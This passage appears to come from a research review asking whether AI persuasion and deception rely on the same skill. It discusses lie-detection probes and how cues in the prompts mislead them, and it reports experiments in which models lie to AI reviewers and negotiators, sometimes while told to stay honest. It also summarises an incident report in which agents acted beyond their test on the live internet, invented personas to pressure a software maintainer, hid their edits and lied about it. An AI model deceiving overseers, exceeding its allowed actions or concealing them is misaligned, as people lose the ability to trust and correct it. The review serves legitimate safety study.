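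A simplified model with only two numbers in its activation vector shows how. The first number is 1 if the prompt tells the model to play a part, and the second is 1 if what it says is false. In the training data, every lie comes from a model playing a part and every honest answer comes from an ordinary assistant:

| | Playing a part | Saying something false |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in the training data | 1 | 1 |
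| Honest answers in the training data | 0 | 0 |

A probe that uses only the first number will classify this data perfectly, and so will one that uses only the second. If the new data has the same pattern, the first probe will transfer perfectly even though it doesn't measure falsehood. If the model is playing a part in every new example, the first probe's AUROC will drop to 0.5.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. But every prompt for a lie invited the model to play a fiction game, while every prompt for an honest answer was a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference.

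von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for the problem directly. They had models answer questions as themselves and as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it. Then the researchers put the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer rely on differences between prompts.

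They also made truth conflict with obedience. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, 11, comes in square ones. Three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes got these AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth conflicts with obedience |
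|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The first probe seems to have relied mostly on the prompts, and both it and the second tended to classify obedience as honesty. The third gave reversed results on several of the tests.

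Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a flat-earther as lying because users see the same false content whether the model is lying or playing a role. One could object that the model isn't lying, just as an actor isn't, but the arithmetic test avoids most of this problem. The researchers also built a probe from examples in which the correct answer broke an instruction, and it scored 0.98 on both versions of the character test. Researchers can therefore remove a misleading cue once they know about it, but von Klinski and colleagues warn that there are probably many more.

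These cues would seriously confound a comparison of persuasion with deceiving overseers. A model in a persuasion experiment usually has an assigned goal, a role and a listener to influence, and so does a model that researchers have told to deceive a developer. A probe could transfer between the two by detecting any of these.

A probe's failure to transfer is also hard to interpret, because the model might use the same mechanism for both tasks while the probe responds to wording that appears in only one of them. The low scores on Liars' Bench are therefore weak evidence that different lies need different skills, and even weaker evidence that lying and persuading do.

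A perfect lie probe would help measure how often a model lies, but it would presumably react to clumsy lies as well as good ones, so it would not measure how well the model lies. To learn about skill, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its success changes. In a small experiment of this type, Al Zami and colleagues pushed a model's activations in the direction associated with deceptive characters, and the model disclosed a hidden fact less often. This changed what the model tended to reveal, which is different from changing how well it could keep a suspicious person from finding out.

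None of these studies tried a persuasion probe on lies to overseers, or a deception probe on truthful persuasion. A careful test would keep the prompt the same and have a model produce true arguments, false arguments, true reports and false reports. Researchers could train a probe to tell true arguments from true reports, a difference that doesn't involve lying, and then check whether it gives false reports higher persuasion scores than true ones. If it did, they could remove the part of the activations the probe uses and measure how well the model still persuaded voters and fooled a developer when told to.

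## What happens when the same models are tested on both

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models a persuasion task and a deception task under matching conditions, which none of the training and probe studies did. The targets were other AI models. In most of the study, the influencers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each influencer faced three target models, and four of the five settings together produced more than 52,000 usable conversations.

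Smith and colleagues define persuasion as influencing a target through information, arguments or framing, without lies or threats. They define deception as feeding the target false information, and coercion as threatening or imposing negative consequences. Their definition of persuasion is narrower than the usual one, which can include falsehoods. They write that deception requires "qualitatively different competencies" from persuasion, namely identifying what the target can't check and keeping a false story consistent. This is a premise of the study, not a finding, and because they didn't measure either competency on its own, their results bear on it only indirectly.

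### Negotiating a meeting

In one setting, two AI assistants had to agree on an hour for their users to meet, and each could see only its own user's calendar. Out of eight hours, each user had one favourite, which the other had already booked, and exactly one hour was acceptable to both. The influencing assistant scored 1 for its user's favourite hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting.

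In the baseline, the assistant negotiated fairly. In the persuasion condition, it had to go for the favourite hour and hold out for it without making anything up. The deception condition had the same goal and the same instruction to hold out, but the assistant no longer had to stick to the truth. The three conditions had about 2,000 negotiations each:

| | Favourite hour | Another acceptable hour | No meeting | Average score |
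|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

The assistant got the user's favourite hour 13 times as often with persuasion as with fair negotiation, but on average persuasion gained the user nothing, because more than a third of the negotiations ended without a meeting. With deception, the assistant got the favourite hour almost twice as often as with persuasion, and far fewer negotiations ended without a meeting. Even among negotiations that ended with a meeting, it got the favourite hour 80% of the time with deception and 56% with persuasion.

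The gap between the baseline and persuasion probably overstates the effect of argument. Only the influencing assistants had instructions to be stubborn, and a stubborn assistant would sometimes have won without making any arguments. Persuasion and deception are easier to compare, since the main difference between them was permission to lie.

Permission to lie mattered most against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also served as a target. Sonnet gave up the hour in 1% of negotiations when the other assistant could only argue, and in 53% when the other assistant could lie. When the other assistant could only argue, Sonnet nearly always offered the hour that suited both users, and the negotiation usually failed because the other assistant wouldn't accept it. The other two targets, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, gave way to persuasion about half the time or more, and to deception more than 80% of the time.

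Lying about a calendar requires little of either competency that Smith and colleagues attribute to deceivers. The liar knows that its counterpart can't see the calendar, and the lie has to hold up for at most 12 messages. So this setting shows that false facts moved AI negotiators more than arguments did, but not that the models were more skilled at deceiving than at persuading.

Of the negotiations that involved threats, 53.5% ended with a meeting at the threatening party's favourite hour and 44.7% ended without a meeting. Those negotiations had a lower message limit by mistake, so the figures aren't comparable with the others.

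### Lies where there should have been none

Three other settings are closer to deceiving an overseer. In each, an AI reviewer with access to the relevant documents had to approve or reject a proposal with a documented flaw. The flaw concerned data privacy, computer code or research methods. Among attempts that followed the instructions, persuasion raised the approval rate by about 18 percentage points and deception by about 36. Across all runs, including those in which the influencer refused or broke the rules, the effects were about 19 and 31 points. Part of each effect arises because influencers could keep trying after a rejection, while baseline runs stopped at the first decision.

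The gap between 36 and 18 probably reflects the reviewers' susceptibility to false information more than the influencers' skills. A model that is allowed to lie can still use every honest argument it had before, so its results should improve even if its abilities are the same. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models are better at deceiving than at persuading.

The persuasion runs also weren't free of deception. The instructions told the influencer to rely on the documented evidence and invent nothing, yet 57% of the persuasion runs contained at least one false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The rates varied a great deal between models:

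| | False claims when told to persuade honestly | False claims when free to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 59% |

Grok made false claims more often when it was supposed to be honest than GPT-5.4 did when it was free to lie. Grok and Gemini each made false claims at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

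Some of these false claims may have been honest mistakes. After each run, the researchers asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. In 18% of persuasion runs, it had made a false claim and admitted to a falsehood. Smith and colleagues treat admitted falsehoods as a lower limit on deliberate deception, so the share of persuasion runs with a deliberate lie was probably between 18% and 57%. The language model that flagged the claims also made errors, although human annotators agreed with 85% of its flags. It counted only statements that the documents contradicted, which left out inventions that nobody could check.

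A made-up example shows what this does to a comparison of the two abilities. Suppose that two models would each raise approval by 10 points through honest argument and by 40 points through lying. One never lies when told to persuade, and the other lies in 80% of its persuasion runs. The first will show a persuasion effect of 10 points and the second an effect of

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 40 = 34 \text{ points},$$

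although they are equally good at honest persuasion. With several such models, persuasion scores would also start to track deception scores, simply because some of the persuasion scores would consist of deception.

The real contamination seems to have been milder than this, and models can evidently win many of their approvals through honest argument. Reviewers approved about 30% of the time in persuasion runs with a false claim and 24% of the time in those without one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each won approval in 31% of their persuasion runs, though GPT-5.4 made false claims at a sixth of Gemini's rate. Grok made more false claims than any other model and won approval in only 15% of its runs.

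Smith and colleagues' figure of 18 points excludes every run with a false claim. It is close to the 19 points for all runs, which is reassuring about the average, but excluding those runs skews the sample. Only 37% of persuasion runs remained, and they came disproportionately from models that stick to the facts. In the research-methods setting, none of Grok's persuasion runs qualified.

The deception figure has the opposite bias. A deception run qualified only if the influencer made a false claim and later admitted to lying. Requiring an admission excludes honest mistakes, as intended, but it would also exclude a skilled liar, which would keep lying when the researchers asked. In the deception runs, Gemini admitted to 100% of its false claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 18%.

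A researcher can either keep the runs with false claims and measure a mixture, or drop them and compare two differently selected groups. A better design would stop false claims from reaching the reviewer, perhaps with a second program that checks each message against the documents. Smith and colleagues also suggest designs that constrain what the influencer can do.

### Were the best persuaders also the best deceivers?

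Smith and colleagues report effects for each influencer with each target, and say that no clear leader emerges, either for influence in general or for any one kind. Averaging their figures over the three targets, and over the three reviewer settings, still gives a rough answer. These averages include every run, so they reflect willingness as well as ability:

| | Reviewers: persuasion (points) | Reviewers: deception (points) | Negotiation: persuasion (score) | Negotiation: deception (score) |
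|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +25 | +37 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | +24 | +40 | +0.02 | +0.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +20 | +30 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +19 | +33 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | +5 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | +9 | +19 | −0.15 | +0.36 |

With reviewers, the same four models lead in both persuasion and deception, and the correlation between the two is 0.90. In the negotiation, the correlation is −0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best persuader and the worst deceiver in that test, while Grok was the worst persuader but a fairly good deceiver.

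Six models are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.31 to 0.99, and for the second from −0.91 to 0.63. The study also has no separate measure of general ability, so even the 0.90 correlation might only reflect capable models doing well at everything.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to deceive reviewers in up to 69% of runs and to persuade them in up to 13%, so its low deception score largely reflects reluctance. Excluding it raises the correlation with reviewers to 0.96, but the result then depends heavily on Grok being weak at both.

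The negotiation scores have a different problem. They reward judgement about when to stop pushing, which isn't quite persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first at persuasion partly because it settled at the right time. Against a copy of itself, it accepted the compromise every time and scored exactly what a fair negotiator would have. Grok held out against the same opponent and scored zero in every run that Smith and colleagues sampled. Lying made this judgement less necessary because the other side gave in more often.

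A model's persuasion score in one reviewer setting was also a poor guide to its persuasion score in another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best persuader on privacy and on code and the worst on research methods. The correlations across the six models are:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception, both on privacy | 0.94 |
| Persuasion and deception, both on code | 0.66 |
| Persuasion and deception, both on research methods | 0.46 |
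| Persuasion on privacy and persuasion on code | 0.65 |
| Persuasion on privacy and persuasion on research methods | −0.30 |
| Persuasion on code and persuasion on research methods | −0.47 |

With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the first correlation does. But if the pattern is real, a model that is good at persuading a privacy reviewer is likely to be good at deceiving one, and may be bad at persuading a reviewer of research methods. The topic and the audience would then matter more than whether the model is arguing or lying. Some of the agreement between persuasion and deception within each setting may come from the false claims in the persuasion runs.

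The fifth setting tested only persuasion, with a partly different set of models, and part of the ranking reversed again. Two AI agents researched related problems and shared a forum, where one secretly tried to draw the other away from its assigned line of research. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weak persuader of reviewers, raised the rate at which its colleague changed direction by an average of 56 points over the baseline. GPT-5.4, one of the best persuaders of reviewers, raised it by only 7 points. Results were similarly uneven between finance and health in Google DeepMind's experiments with people, so a single score for "persuasion" may be no more meaningful than a single score for influence.

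In all of these results, one AI system is influencing another. The reviewer settings are therefore fairly realistic for a company that uses models to check other models, although none of the organisations that Smith and colleagues consulted had automated its privacy reviews. They are a poor substitute for a study of voters, because the kind of target can change a persuasion score a lot. When o3 had to find out its target's views in Moore and colleagues' games, it did far better with people than with a program. No setting had a mass audience either. The reviewers were overseers of a sort, but each judged a single proposal over at most eight messages, which barely tests the consistency that an agent would need over hundreds of reports.

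### Hiding a role and winning a vote

Party games seem to offer a more natural test, because some players have to hide their role and also persuade the group to vote against somebody innocent. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They kill other players at night, and by day everyone argues about who the wolves are and votes to eliminate a suspect. Among Us, a video game about impostors in a spaceship's crew, works in much the same way.

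Researchers disagree about what such games measure. Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso presented Among Us as a test of deception, while Mateusz Idziejczak and colleagues built a similar game to assess persuasion. *Beyond Survival* (2025) lists persuasion, ambiguity and deception together as the ways Werewolf players influence votes. According to *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), researchers who worked with Werewolf earlier mostly trained better players and scored them by wins and losses.

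A win rate can't separate the two abilities. If a wolf has to both avoid suspicion and swing the vote, and it wins 42% of its games, it might succeed at the first 60% of the time and the second 70% of the time, or the other way round. Players also tend not to listen to someone they already suspect, so a wolf that hides badly will look unpersuasive however well it argues.

Some newer studies partly avoid this problem. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports each model's win rate as a wolf separately from its win rate as a villager. Villagers also have to win votes, but they have much less to hide, so a model that does well as a villager and badly as a wolf probably has trouble hiding information. The comparison is rough, because villagers also need to detect lies and depend on their teammates. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*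 (2025) divides a small version of the related game Mafia into the three tasks in its title. Disclosing is the closest to honest persuasion, since a player who reveals something true still has to convince the others.

Other researchers look at single statements. In *WOLF* (2025), the speaker and the other players each label whether a statement is deceptive. These labels show whether a lie went unnoticed, even if the wolf later lost. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* measures how an accusation changes a listener's beliefs about both the accused and the accuser. This could help distinguish the two abilities, because a wolf that makes the group suspect a villager has persuaded the group, and if it does so without drawing suspicion to itself, it has also stayed hidden.

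One advantage of games over the reviewer settings is that models have less reason to refuse, because lying is part of the rules. But this also makes games unlike most oversight, since every player knows from the start that somebody is lying, whereas a developer reading a coding agent's report may suspect nothing. Players also judge one another mainly by what they say and how they vote, with no command log to check.

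### A model that tried both on a real person

In all of these tests, the researchers or the rules gave the model a reason to influence somebody, but the Claude Mythos 5 agents that set up fake accounts had no such instruction. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs between 25 and 28 July in which the institute gave seven models cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

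In the most serious case, an agent tried to get an outside software project to accept its code by inventing several people and using them to urge one of the project's maintainers to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Semafor reports that the agent also falsely told people it had made an innocent mistake. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

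That sequence includes nearly all the behaviors this report has tried to separate. The agent tried to persuade the maintainer, deceived people about who was asking, concealed what it had done and then lied about it. This one case shows that a model can combine these behaviors without being instructed to.

A single model doing several things in a row can't show whether they draw on one skill, because that would be expected under any of the three views. The agent's failure, like a wolf's loss, isn't very informative either, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the agent argued badly, hid badly or met a careful maintainer.

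The agent's overseer was AISI, not the maintainer. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. It had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened, so the agent may have needed no skill at concealment to go unnoticed for that long.

The incident is an even weaker guide to how often this happens. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. AISI had also switched off some of the usual safety filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge, though agents sometimes exceeded them even with correct instructions. AISI still doesn't know when the agent understood that the people it was writing to were real. If it thought they were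 part of the exercise, its behaviour was closer to playing Werewolf than to lying to a person.
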